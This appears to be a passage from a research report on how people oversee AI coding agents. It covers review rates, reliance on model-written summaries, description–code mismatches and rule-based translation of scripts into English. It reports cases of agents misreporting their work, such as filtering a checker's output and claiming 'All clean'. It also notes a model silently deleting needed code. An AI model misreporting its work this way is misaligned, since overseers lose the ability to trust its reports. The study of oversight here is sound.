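Four people are far too few to estimate a rate, and a person can understand a script without counting its functions. But these engineers had both a plan and a program to read, as an overseer might have, and they put most of their effort into the plan. They could also open the finished Excel file and see whether it looked right, which was easier than reading the code.

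### Pull requests that nobody commented on

Much larger studies count the reviews that people leave on pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. Of these, 20,621 (61%) had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a review, 7,625 had been reviewed only by AI. The other 5,350, about 16% of the total, had some recorded human involvement.

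The 16% figure is less alarming than it looks, because many pull requests by people get no human review either. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared agents' and people's pull requests within projects that had both.

| Who left a recorded review | Agent-written, all projects (33,596) | Agent-written, shared projects (9,616) | Human-written, shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
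| Only AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared projects, agent-written changes were slightly more likely to get a review, and people took part about equally often (30.1% for agent-written changes and 30.8% for human-written ones). The low overall figure therefore seems to depend more on the projects than on who wrote the code. But the comparison is rough because the researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

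About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Many of the other comments assessed the code, but they were counted together with comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

None of this shows how many people read the code. A maintainer can study a change for an hour, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, and Duma and colleagues would count that change as unreviewed. Someone else can write "lgtm" after reading only the title, and that would count as a review. The 16% figure may therefore be much lower than the share of changes somebody read, and it is probably higher than the share somebody assessed in writing.

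*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a somewhat better measure, the share of pull requests with a formal review by a person other than the author, though on GitHub such a review can be an approval without any comment. The study covers public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Changes with traceable AI involvement typically had a lower human review rate than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. For a group labelled "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

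This conflicts with the near-equal rates that Duma and colleagues found, but the two studies cover different projects and count reviews differently. AI developers may also be unusually willing to let agents' work through. Either way, the records can show that nobody approved a change, but not whether a reviewer who approved one read more than the description.

### Asking the model what it did

The clearest examples of people reading a model's summary instead of the code come from interviews. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at a US university about how they check code written by a model. One, a life scientist, described what they do when they don't want to look through a new version: "I'll ask it, 'What did you change in this version?'"

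Four of the 14 scientists said they used the model's explanations to check its code, and about as many said they read the code line by line. O'Brien calls relying on explanations circular, because the explanation is as unverified as the code until someone compares it with an outside source such as the documentation. Many of the scientists had turned to a model because they found the documentation hard to use.

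The most common check, used by eleven of the scientists, was to run the code and look at the results. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the code. People who skip the code do not necessarily turn to a summary. But an overseer judging a plan has no results to look at unless someone has done a dry run, so the summary may be the only shortcut left.

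People's reports of how they read code should also be treated with some caution. One scientist who described reading line by line had accepted a 40-line signal-processing program that used a smoothing window twice as long as requested. The program also never merged events that were close together, although a comment in the code described that step. The scientist noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it. Another scientist who reported reading line by line asked a model to add a feature to a camera-control script of about 250 lines. The model also removed the code that turned the cameras on, and the scientist found out the next day that they had recorded nothing overnight. However, even a careful reader of the new version could miss the deletion.

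People with little programming experience usually ask for explanations of code. In the first study reported in *IntelliExplain*, ten students used a chatbot to work on programs that contained errors. They asked for a complete line-by-line explanation in over 85% of their conversations. Half of the students later said the explanations were too long or complicated, and the researchers suspect that people skim them without fully understanding them. Many students also struggled with technical terms such as "recursion" (when a function calls itself).

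In roughly a third of conversations, the students asked the chatbot to act out what the program would do. It sometimes made up a final result that matched the expected one, which misled students who relied on it. When the students told the chatbot how to fix a program, only about 40% of their instructions were accurate. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, which is very old, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks it got wrong, so we can infer little about current models from the accuracy figures. The students' habit of asking for an explanation is less likely to be out of date, since reading unfamiliar code hasn't become any easier.

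Professional programmers ask for explanations too. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the 996 who described how they use AI in reviews, 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth was an intern there.

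Some developers who were interviewed had asked AI for summaries, but others had asked for a line-by-line walkthrough or put specific questions about likely problems, which can lead to closer reading. The 79% figure is therefore not the share who read summaries instead of code. Interviewees used AI this way more often when a change was large or complex, or when they didn't know that part of the code. Help is most valuable in those cases, but reviewers are also least able to tell whether the explanation is right.

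### More code than people have time to review

People have more reason to look for shortcuts when agents write code faster than anyone can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

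The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The reviews that people still did were less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Another 50% or so got a silent approval, meaning one without a comment, and that share barely changed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Duma and colleagues could not see silent approvals in their data. At this company, they were more common than written reviews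 even before the goal was set, which is a good reason not to treat a lack of comments as proof that nobody looked at the code.

A reviewer with twice as many changes to approve, each of them longer, has to spend less time per line or more time reviewing. Many probably spent less time per line, but the company's data don't include how long anyone spent reading or what they read. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but reversals are a crude measure that can miss lasting defects.

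Newman and colleagues found similar pressure among the developers they surveyed. At least half the time, 41% felt pressure to review faster and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. The pressure had become more common since the arrival of AI-written code according to 42%, and rarer according to 13%. For less thorough reviews, the figures were 47% and 19%. One interviewee complained of colleagues who "want an approval, they don't want a review".

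Most respondents said that AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up. This may be because people turn to these tools when they are already overloaded.

### When the description comes first

The layout of a review tool may also encourage people to rely on prose, since people often stick with whatever a tool shows them first. A pull request on GitHub opens on its description and discussion, with the changed code on a separate tab. Claude Code's approval prompt for workflows also puts prose before the script. Cursor instead showed changes inside the editor where the developers were already working, and the developers mostly read those changes. No study found for this report tested whether the layout made the difference.

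Future tools may go further in this direction. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers become supervisors of agents, with AI adding context to each change before the review begins. Under this proposal, people would still make the key decisions, but reviewers would have a good deal of model-written prose to read before reaching the code.

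A description doesn't have to replace reading, however. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects and surveyed 64 developers. The developers most valued descriptions that gave the purpose of a change and explained the code. But a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted best predicted whether reviewers engaged with a change and whether the project accepted it.

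This suggests that a good description can prompt reviewers to read the code. For example, an author might ask them to check what the file-deletion script does when the legal register is offline, but only if the author had thought of that problem. The study shows only a correlation between such requests and reviewer engagement, and careful authors may also do other things that reviewers appreciate.

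Pirouzkhah and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that pull requests with longer descriptions took longer to close. This is weak evidence either way about whether people mainly use descriptions to avoid reading the code. If they did, longer descriptions might be expected to shorten the wait, but complicated changes probably need both a longer description and a longer review. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, nine of the 32 participants read the prompt shown beside the code as well as the code itself, using the prompt as documentation to understand what the code was for.

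The pull requests that Pirouzkhah and colleagues analysed came from a 2019 archive, before agents wrote either code or descriptions. Descriptions seem to have become more informative since then. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common, while 20% said more common. Yet 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said less often. When a model may have written both the change and its description, a clear description is much weaker evidence that the author understands the change. A reviewer who relies on the description also has to trust that it is accurate.

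*The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (Collante, Abedu and colleagues, 2025) found that pull requests where developers had used GPT for help were resolved in a median of 9 hours, compared with 23 for others. Reviewers might have saved that time by trusting the model's account of the code or by using the model to fix problems sooner, so the faster reviews don't show how often reviewers read a summary instead of the code.

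### When people still read closely

Some professionals still read the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the company set its goal, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to complete after the first human review. Reviewers do not seem to have paid less attention to code because AI wrote it. Human review declined for the company's pull requests in general, which suggests that volume was the main cause.

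Experience with agents doesn't necessarily make people lazier reviewers. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, developers who had used Cursor before reviewed the diff about as often as the group as a whole (66% of the time when code had changed). They read the explanation only 18% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, with no apparent effect on their success rate. They may have learned that the explanations added little once they had seen the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combines a survey with observations of 13 experienced developers, takes a similar view in its title.

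People also read code for reasons other than catching mistakes. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues was reluctant to hand reviews to an agent because reading changes was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Someone who will have to maintain a program for years has a strong reason to learn how it works, but an overseer approving a script that will run once has much less reason to, even if the script can do more damage.

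Reviewers have traditionally also adjusted their effort to the author, reading a trusted colleague's work quickly and a newcomer's more carefully. Several developers interviewed said this no longer works well because they can't tell how much of a change the author has thought about. One now reviews every pull request as carefully as an intern's code. That is sensible, but hard to sustain with twice as many pull requests.

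Reviewers also often read code closely after they see something go wrong. The engineers Catalan and colleagues observed mostly accepted the script once the Excel file looked right. The one who looked further had noticed inconsistencies in the output. This habit is efficient when a mistake only means trying again. With the file-deletion script, however, the first visible sign of trouble might be the legal department asking for a file that no longer exists.

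## Does relying on a summary undo the benefit of code?

A sceptic can argue that an overseer who approves a script after reading only the agent's summary gains nothing from the code. Everything the overseer knows about the plan comes from prose written by the same model that would otherwise have written a prose plan. The summary lacks the code's precision, and the overseer has no assurance that it matches what will run.

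An agent might summarise the file-deletion script like this: "Finds customer files that nobody has modified for two years, skips files under legal hold, deletes the rest and emails their owners." An overseer could match every clause to lines in the script, but the clause about legal holds (lines 12 and 13) omits that the script deletes held files when the legal register is offline. Someone who reads only the summary knows no more about that case than someone who read the original prose plan.

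Summaries create a similar problem for faithfulness. An agent can depart from a prose plan, while a computer runs a script as written. But the model can misdescribe the script when it summarises it, so what someone reads in the summary may still differ from what the computer does.

A summary still has an advantage over a prose plan, because somebody can compare it with the script before anything runs, whereas nobody can compare a prose plan with actions that the agent has not yet taken. It can also be more specific, because the script has already fixed details such as the 730-day cut-off. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest if summaries are often wrong or vague and nobody checks them.

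### Descriptions that don't match the change

In the largest study of such mismatches, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests written by five agents. They classed 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) as strongly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

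The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were unfinished or consisted of stock phrases.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers may often notice the mismatches, or agents that write bad descriptions may also write bad code, and the adjustment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

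Copilot also accounts for much of the gap. It wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only 8 of those 234. Some were probably unfinished work that nobody would have merged, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Projects accepted most of the flagged pull requests from the other four agents (107 of 172, or 62%), compared with about 82% of their unflagged ones.

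The 1.7% figure is uncertain because the researchers used a fairly crude score to find mismatches. The score is based on whether the length of the description suits the amount of code, whether the types of file it mentions are the types that changed, and whether its wording suits the task. In a hand-labelled sample of 600, the score flagged 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches. Adjusting for both kinds of error would raise the rate to about 2.4%. This estimate is also rough, because the 600 were not a simple random sample and the researchers used them to choose the score's cut-off.

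A summary with a serious omission can also do well on this kind of score. The summary of the file-deletion script would probably score well because it is a sensible length for fifteen lines of code, mentions the right files and describes the right task. But it leaves out the one fact that should stop the overseer from approving the script.

Checking every claim gives a much higher figure. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents had written about their own work with the session records, and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. This doesn't contradict the 1.7%, because a report can be accurate overall and still contain one bad claim. But one bad claim about legal holds is enough to mislead an overseer. The reports described completed work,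 so the rate may be different for summaries of scripts that have not yet run.

Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 71 of these (21%), the agent had promised behaviour that the code didn't produce under some condition. One case closely resembles the flaw in the file-deletion script. An agent reported that a function filtered certain sessions out of a list before showing it to the user. The function did contain the filter, and the tests passed. But under one condition, an earlier step finished without collecting the sessions to exclude, so the filter removed nothing.

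### Errors in summaries of code

In *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024), Java experts checked 411 program summaries written by seven models and found errors in 130 of the summaries (32%). Only about 3% of the individual descriptions of variables, functions and other elements were wrong, but each summary contains many descriptions. If each description independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, a summary with ten descriptions will contain at least one error about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

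The experts needed half an hour or more per summary on average, partly because they often had to search for documentation. Few overseers would spend that long checking a summary meant to save them time.

Those models are old. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that, during the development of a program written entirely by AI, 91% to 94% of the agents' explanations of how code works were accurate. Even so, roughly one in four or five responses contained an error of some kind.

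Errors in a summary can also reverse the meaning of a code change. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) examined commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to code changes. Between 14% and 22% of the messages generated by three small models contained made-up or contradictory content. One message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol, but the change added support for versions below 3.

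Some errors in summaries concern the code's purpose, which an overseer often can't work out from the program. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) reviewed 300 summaries and sorted the errors. In 35% of cases the summary misdescribed what the code did. In another 33% it added irrelevant material, often a purpose or use that nobody could confirm from the code. An overseer might be reassured by a model's claim that the file-deletion script "implements the company's retention policy", even if the model had guessed it.

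These studies mostly count false statements. The experts who checked the Java summaries were not asked to judge completeness, and none of the four types of error in *ReFEree* is an omission. A summary could therefore pass all of these checks without mentioning an important flaw in the code.

### When the model describes what the code should do

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made small alterations to programs to test whether a model's summaries would reveal the flaws. Some summaries were too general to distinguish the altered program from the original, and others described the original behaviour. For example, the researchers deleted a line that advances a counter in merge sort, a standard way of sorting a list. The summary still included that step, presumably because merge sort normally has it.

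In another case, the altered program printed the contents of a shopping cart but kept the label "Wallet:", and the model's description followed the label. This is a problem for overseers because they most need help when a program does something unexpected, which is also when a model may describe the expected behavior instead.

Names can mislead models in the same way. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated programs, without changing what the code did. They asked four models to choose between a correct description and a description of the program that the names came from. Three models chose correctly about 99% of the time with the original names but only 73% to 79% with the misleading ones. The fourth, GPT-3.5, fell from 93% to 52%, close to guessing. Neutral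 names such as `var0` made almost no difference to the three stronger models, so the misleading names must have caused most of the errors.

Neither special prompts nor extra training removed the four models' sensitivity to names. These models are old, and current ones may well do better. But the names in the file-deletion script are more subtly misleading than names from an unrelated program. A function called `on_hold` usually reports whether a file is on hold, so a model that relies on the name will be right except when the lookup fails.

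Removing descriptive names from code may not be a solution, because it can make summaries worse. When Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed such names from programs in *When Names Disappear*, the scores for GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Given a Minesweeper game without its names, GPT-4o no longer recognised the game and described the code line by line.

The scoring rewarded summaries that captured the purpose of the code, so a lower-scoring summary isn't always worse for an overseer. A line-by-line account of the file-deletion script would be more likely to mention the error handler. But removing the names also made models worse at predicting what programs would output, with accuracy on one benchmark falling from 86% to 76%. An overseer might do best with both a summary of the code's purpose and a line-by-line account, though nobody seems to have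 tested this.

Comments can mislead too. In one of the Java summaries, a model described the wrong input format because a leftover comment contained an old pattern. The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one study in which carefully written pull request descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers, and another in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

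### How much detection is left

A small model shows how these factors combine. Suppose a script contains a serious flaw, and let:

- *r* be the chance that the overseer reads the code;
- *c* be the chance that they catch the flaw if they read it;
- *s* be the chance that the summary discloses the flaw;
- *n* be the chance that an overseer who reads only the summary notices the flaw if it is disclosed there.

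The chance of detection is then *rc* + (1 − *r*)*sn*. The first term covers overseers who read the code, and the second covers those who rely on the summary.

With *r* = 0.2, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.6 and *n* = 0.5, the overseer catches 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34 of such flaws. If a machine check also catches 30% of flaws, independently of the overseer, a flaw gets through only when both miss it. Detection then rises to 1 − (0.66 × 0.7), or about 0.54.

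All these inputs are illustrative. The value of *c* is close to the detection rates in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, but no study measures *s* or *n* for agents' scripts. Each row below therefore changes one input and keeps the rest the same, to show its effect.

| Change | Overseer alone | With the machine check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| The overseer always reads the code (*r* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
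| The overseer never reads the code (*r* = 0) | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| The summary rarely discloses the flaw (*s* = 0.2) | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| The overseer nearly always notices a disclosed flaw (*n* = 0.9) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| The overseer can't read code (*c* = 0) | 0.24 | 0.47 |

If a prose plan disclosed the same flaws as often as the summary does, and no tool could check it, the overseer would catch 0.30 of them. With code, reading one script in five would add only 0.04, but the machine check would add another 0.20. On these numbers, the sceptic is mostly right about the overseer's own reading, but the code plan as a whole would still raise the share of flaws caught from 0.30 to 0.54.

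Reading the code catches more flaws than reading the summary only when *c* is greater than *sn*. An overseer who can't program does better with a summary, and so might a programmer if the summary states the flaw plainly. With *n* = 0.9, someone who reads only the summary catches 54% of the flaws, compared with 50% for someone who reads the code. That advantage disappears quickly if the summary is vague.

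The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that the summary doesn't affect people who also read the code. A summary could direct them to the right lines or lead them to see what they expect. It is also probably least likely to disclose the flaws that matter most, because an AI model that missed a problem when writing the script may miss it again when summarising the script.

The machine check may also catch some of the same flaws as the overseer. Detection stays at 0.34 if the check catches only flaws the overseer would have caught anyway, and rises to 0.64 if it catches only flaws the overseer would have missed. The check's average catch rate of 30% is a poor guide to whether it will catch a particular flaw. For example, the ordinary checks described earlier would miss the flaw in lines 7 and 8.

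### What the code is still good for

Even when the overseer reads only a summary, the script has a definite meaning that other people and tools can use.

Machine checks are the clearest example, because they examine the script rather than the summary. The overseer should see the result directly, since an agent can misreport that too. In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The line it was left with ended "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

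A programmer could also use the code for spot checks, reading only the lines that delete, send or pay for something and the conditions that lead to them. In the file-deletion script, starting at line 14 and working back through `on_hold` leads to the flaw. A large company could also have someone compare a random sample of summaries with their scripts. If 50 comparisons turned up no serious mismatch, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of its summaries had one. That would help it decide how far to trust summaries in general, but it wouldn't protect the company from a bad script outside the sample.

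A second model could write its own summary or check the first one. If its chance of disclosing a flaw were also 0.6 and independent of the first model's, the two summaries together would disclose 84% of flaws, and detection without the machine check would rise from 0.34 to about 0.44. But the same function name may well mislead both models. If the second model disclosed only a fifth of the flaws that the first had missed, detection would rise to just 0.37. The overseer would also have twice as much to read.

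How well the second model catches unfaithful claims depends heavily on its instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the session records. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. When they had it check each claim against the record for particular kinds of error, it caught 87%, and the share of its alarms that were false fell from 21% to 9%. The researchers had identified those kinds of error in other reports from the same collection of sessions, so the method may work less well on reports from other sources.

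This is encouraging, but the task was to find bad claims in a report, and a summary can omit a flaw without making a false claim. A better request might be "List every case in which this script deletes a file without confirming that it is not under legal hold," though somebody still has to think of asking that. Withholding the comments and the first summary from the second model may also help. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which separating code from unverified comments worked better than telling the model to distrust the comments.

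Finally, the script is a record. If the legal department later asks for a missing file, an investigator can read lines 7 and 8, work out why the script deleted it, and look for other files the script deleted during the same outage. The agent's final report would be much less useful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that such reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions in the log. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

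The company should therefore keep the exact script, the log of what the script did and the summary that the overseer approved. It can then find out whether the overseer missed a warning or never received one, which may show whether it needs more careful overseers or better summaries.

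## Can a readable description be derived from the code itself?

A model-written summary can mislead an overseer because the model selects what goes into it. A description derived from the code removes most of that choice. A translator program turns each part of the script into English by fixed rules, so an error handler always gets a sentence, even if a model's summary would have omitted it. The overseer still has to trust the rules, but they are the same for every script, so someone can test them thoroughly once, which is impossible for summaries that a model writes afresh each time.

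### From literate programming to editable steps

In 1984, the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed literate programming, in which a programmer writes a single document that mixes explanation and code. One tool, WEAVE, turns the document into readable text, and another, TANGLE, extracts the program for the computer. Jupyter notebooks build on this idea by keeping code, notes and results together. But the programmer still writes the explanation by hand, and nothing ensures that it matches the code.

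In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) instead generated the English from the code, a method they call grounded abstraction matching. A user of their spreadsheet assistant typed a request, and a model wrote Python that the user never saw. A rule-based translator then turned the Python into numbered English steps, which the user could edit and resubmit. In one example, a journalist asks for the average length of astronauts' missions. The steps show that the program counts missions by counting the letters "STS", which appear only in the names of Space Shuttle missions. The journalist can correct this without knowing Python.

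In the experiment, 12 people saw these steps and 12 used an interface that prompted them to word their requests well. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took or how many attempts they needed, but the steps helped people see what had gone wrong. When one program counted the Super Bowls that New Orleans had hosted instead of those it had won, a participant noticed at once because the "Host City" column appeared in the steps. People with the steps were also more likely to recognise a partly correct answer and build on it.

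These participants could see the program's results as well as its steps, while an overseer judging a plan usually sees only the steps. Most of them also had at least moderate programming experience. The translator covered only part of one data library, and even there the researchers couldn't always translate literally. Python counts list positions from zero, for instance, so the translator added one before showing a position to the user.

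### Translating Python by rule

In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to Python programs in general. Their software parses a program into a syntax tree, which records how its parts are nested, and then writes English for each part. The English follows a strict grammar that allows only one reading of each sentence, and it keeps the program's names, numbers and conditions.

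In roughly this style, lines 4 to 15 of the file-deletion script might become:

```
There is an on_hold function, whose input is a file, whose output is true or false:
    Try:
        Look up legal hold with file.id then return to hold
        The output is (hold is not empty)
    If any error occurs:
        The output is false
For each file in (list files with folder = "/customers"):
    If file.last_modified >= cutoff, skip this file
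    If on_hold(file), skip this file
    Delete file with file.id
    Send email with file.owner and "We have deleted {file.name}."
```

The paper's sample rules don't include error handlers, so the wording of those lines is a guess.

Fixed rules can produce the loop, the conditions, the order of the steps and the values each step uses, but not a phrase like "look up legal hold", because `get_hold` is only a name. For each library call like this one, a model writes a short phrase, using any documentation it has, and the rules produce the rest of the description. The most important steps, `delete_file` and `get_hold`, are such calls, so the reader learns what they do only if the model's phrases mention it. The company wrote these functions itself, so without documentation the model would have little besides their names to work from.

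A literal translation also leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. "If any error occurs: The output is false" is clear, but it doesn't mention deletion, so the reader has to connect it with the line that skips held files. Literal English did not improve people's judgement in the capture-the-flag experiment, so translation alone may not help much here either.

### Turning gaps into questions

Yuan and colleagues don't expect people to read the whole description. Their system compares it with the user's original request and asks about apparent mismatches.

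A model splits the request into requirements, keeping the user's wording, and the software uses the syntax tree to divide the description into actions and conditions. For each requirement, the software finds the three most similar pieces of the description, and a model selects any that correspond. A model then checks for problems. A requirement with no matching piece may indicate a missing step, and a piece with no matching requirement may be something the user never wanted. Even where the two correspond, the program may use the wrong value or do things in the wrong order.

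The software shows each suspected problem as a question next to the relevant lines. The user can accept the suggested correction, keep the description as it is, or explain what they want. If they ask for a change, a model revises the code and the software updates the description.

In the file-deletion task, the request didn't cover failed lookups, so the system might generate the question, "If the script cannot check whether a file is under legal hold, should it treat the file as not held?" A records manager could answer that immediately, without reading the code or the description. Such questions are probably the most useful part of the system for an overseer. But a model still has to detect the gap in the request, because the fixed rules guarantee only that the error handler appears in the description.

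The system also can't flag a requirement that is missing from both the request and the program. If company policy requires a backup before any deletion but neither mentions it, the system will find no mismatch.

### Checking the code against what the user approved

Once the user has approved the description, the system looks for errors that are hard to judge in English. The model that writes the code also adds assertions, which are statements that must be true at a particular point in the program, and the description includes them. For a sorting function, the assertions might require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. A reader can approve these requirements without understanding how the function sorts.

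The system then uses bounded model checking to look for an input that breaks an assertion. If it finds one, the model gets the failing case and tries to repair the code. Bounded model checking explores every possible run of a program up to a set limit, but none beyond it, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs that someone chose.

A good assertion for the file-deletion script would be that, just before line 14, the register has confirmed that the file is not under legal hold. Checking it with a stand-in for the register that can fail should expose the flaw in lines 7 and 8. But the model has to write that assertion first, because users can only approve the assertions they are shown.

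### What the tests of the method show

Yuan and colleagues tested how many errors a derived description can reveal, using bugs that two models produced on 148 difficult programming tasks. Two experienced programmers judged that, from the description alone, a reader could recognise 156 of 191 bugs from DeepSeek V4 Flash (82%) and 169 of 203 from Claude Opus 4.7 (83%). For most of these, the faulty line and a few lines around it were enough. The remaining bugs mostly involved details of Python or its libraries.

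Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request left something unspecified. In one of the paper's examples, a program silently returns a fallback value instead of reporting an error, as lines 7 and 8 of the file-deletion script do.

These figures are closer to an upper limit on detection than to a detection rate. The programmers had the failing tests and the error messages, so they knew what was wrong before they looked for it in the description. An overseer usually doesn't know that a script has a bug.

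The researchers then tested the full system on 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 tasks in writing trading programs based on finance papers. At first, between 28.7% and 73.2% of programs passed all the tests, depending on the model and the type of task. After review and repair, between 65.4% and 93.5% passed.

This is a large improvement, but a language model played the user. It had the correct program and could answer only the questions it was asked. The result therefore shows that the system asks useful questions of someone who knows the answers. Real overseers may be unsure what they want, or may stop reading the questions carefully after the first twenty.

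Only eight people took part in the main study with real users, four of them professional programmers and four with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks using the new system and three others, which gave each system 16 attempts. The new system's pass rate was between those of the two models in the simulation. Participants gave it the highest ratings for understanding the code and for confidence in using it, though confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy in other experiments.

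Yuan and colleagues did not separately measure whether the descriptions were faithful, reasoning that fixed rules produce most of the text. That is reasonable for loops and conditions, but not for the phrases a model writes.

It is also unclear how much the derived description contributed. When the researchers removed the links between the request and the description, the pass rate on the harder programming tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3% with GPT-5.4, so well-targeted questions matter. But they didn't ask the same kind of questions about an ordinary model-written summary. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from asking people about specific decisions, and rule-based English helps mainly by keeping those decisions in the description.

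### Other ways to tie English to code

*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for plans in which a model carries out some steps and ordinary software carries out the rest. People can view the same plan in formal notation, in plain English or in both side by side. According to the paper, no information is lost between these views, but the English version of its own example leaves out a detail. The formal plan uses an operator that combines two steps into a list without keeping their original labels, while a different NormCode operator would keep them. The English version describes this only as "collecting the following steps together", so a reader can't tell which operator the plan uses.

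Guan and colleagues also point out that their compiler "validates structure, not intent", so a readable plan can be well formed and still do the wrong thing. They have not yet tested whether lawyers, doctors or other experts can find mistakes in the English version.

*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model-written summary but links its phrases to the code. When a developer points at a phrase, the editor highlights the lines it describes. Twenty developers completed 95.0% of programming tasks correctly with this system and 81.7% with a simpler version, in about the same time. The simpler version lacked the links, adjustable levels of detail, and help with editing the summary, so the improvement can't be attributed to the links alone. The developers were also changing code rather than deciding whether to approve it.

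Links make it easier to check what a summary mentions, but they don't show what it leaves out. An editor could reveal these omissions by marking every line of code that no phrase describes. If the summary of the file-deletion script left out the error handler, the editor would mark lines 7 and 8.

A third approach is to have software test an explanation before anyone reads it. *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) applies this to function names, which are very short explanations. The system starts with automatically generated programs whose functions have names like `g1` and `g2`. One model proposes a better name for a function, and a second model writes a new function based on little more than that name. The system then puts the new function into the original program and rejects the name if the program no longer gives the right answers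 on a set of examples.

This check and better information for the first model raised the accuracy of the names from 24% to 82%. But the check rejected so many names that the share of functions with one fell from 97% to 42%. Letting the model try again raised the share to about three-quarters, with 79% accuracy. In two small studies, each with 18 student programmers, the students preferred these names and understood the programs better with them.

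But a name can pass the check and still hide an important difference. In one case, the second model's `findLargestElement` function failed on lists containing only negative numbers, but it passed because no example included such a list. The check would probably approve `on_hold` for the same reason. A second model would write a function that looks the file up in the register, and that function would match the original in every example where the register was working.

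### Previewing what the code will change

Software can describe what the code will change instead of describing the code itself. Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, does this for cloud infrastructure. Engineers write files that describe the servers and other resources they want. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform compares these files with what already exists and lists the changes needed to make them match.

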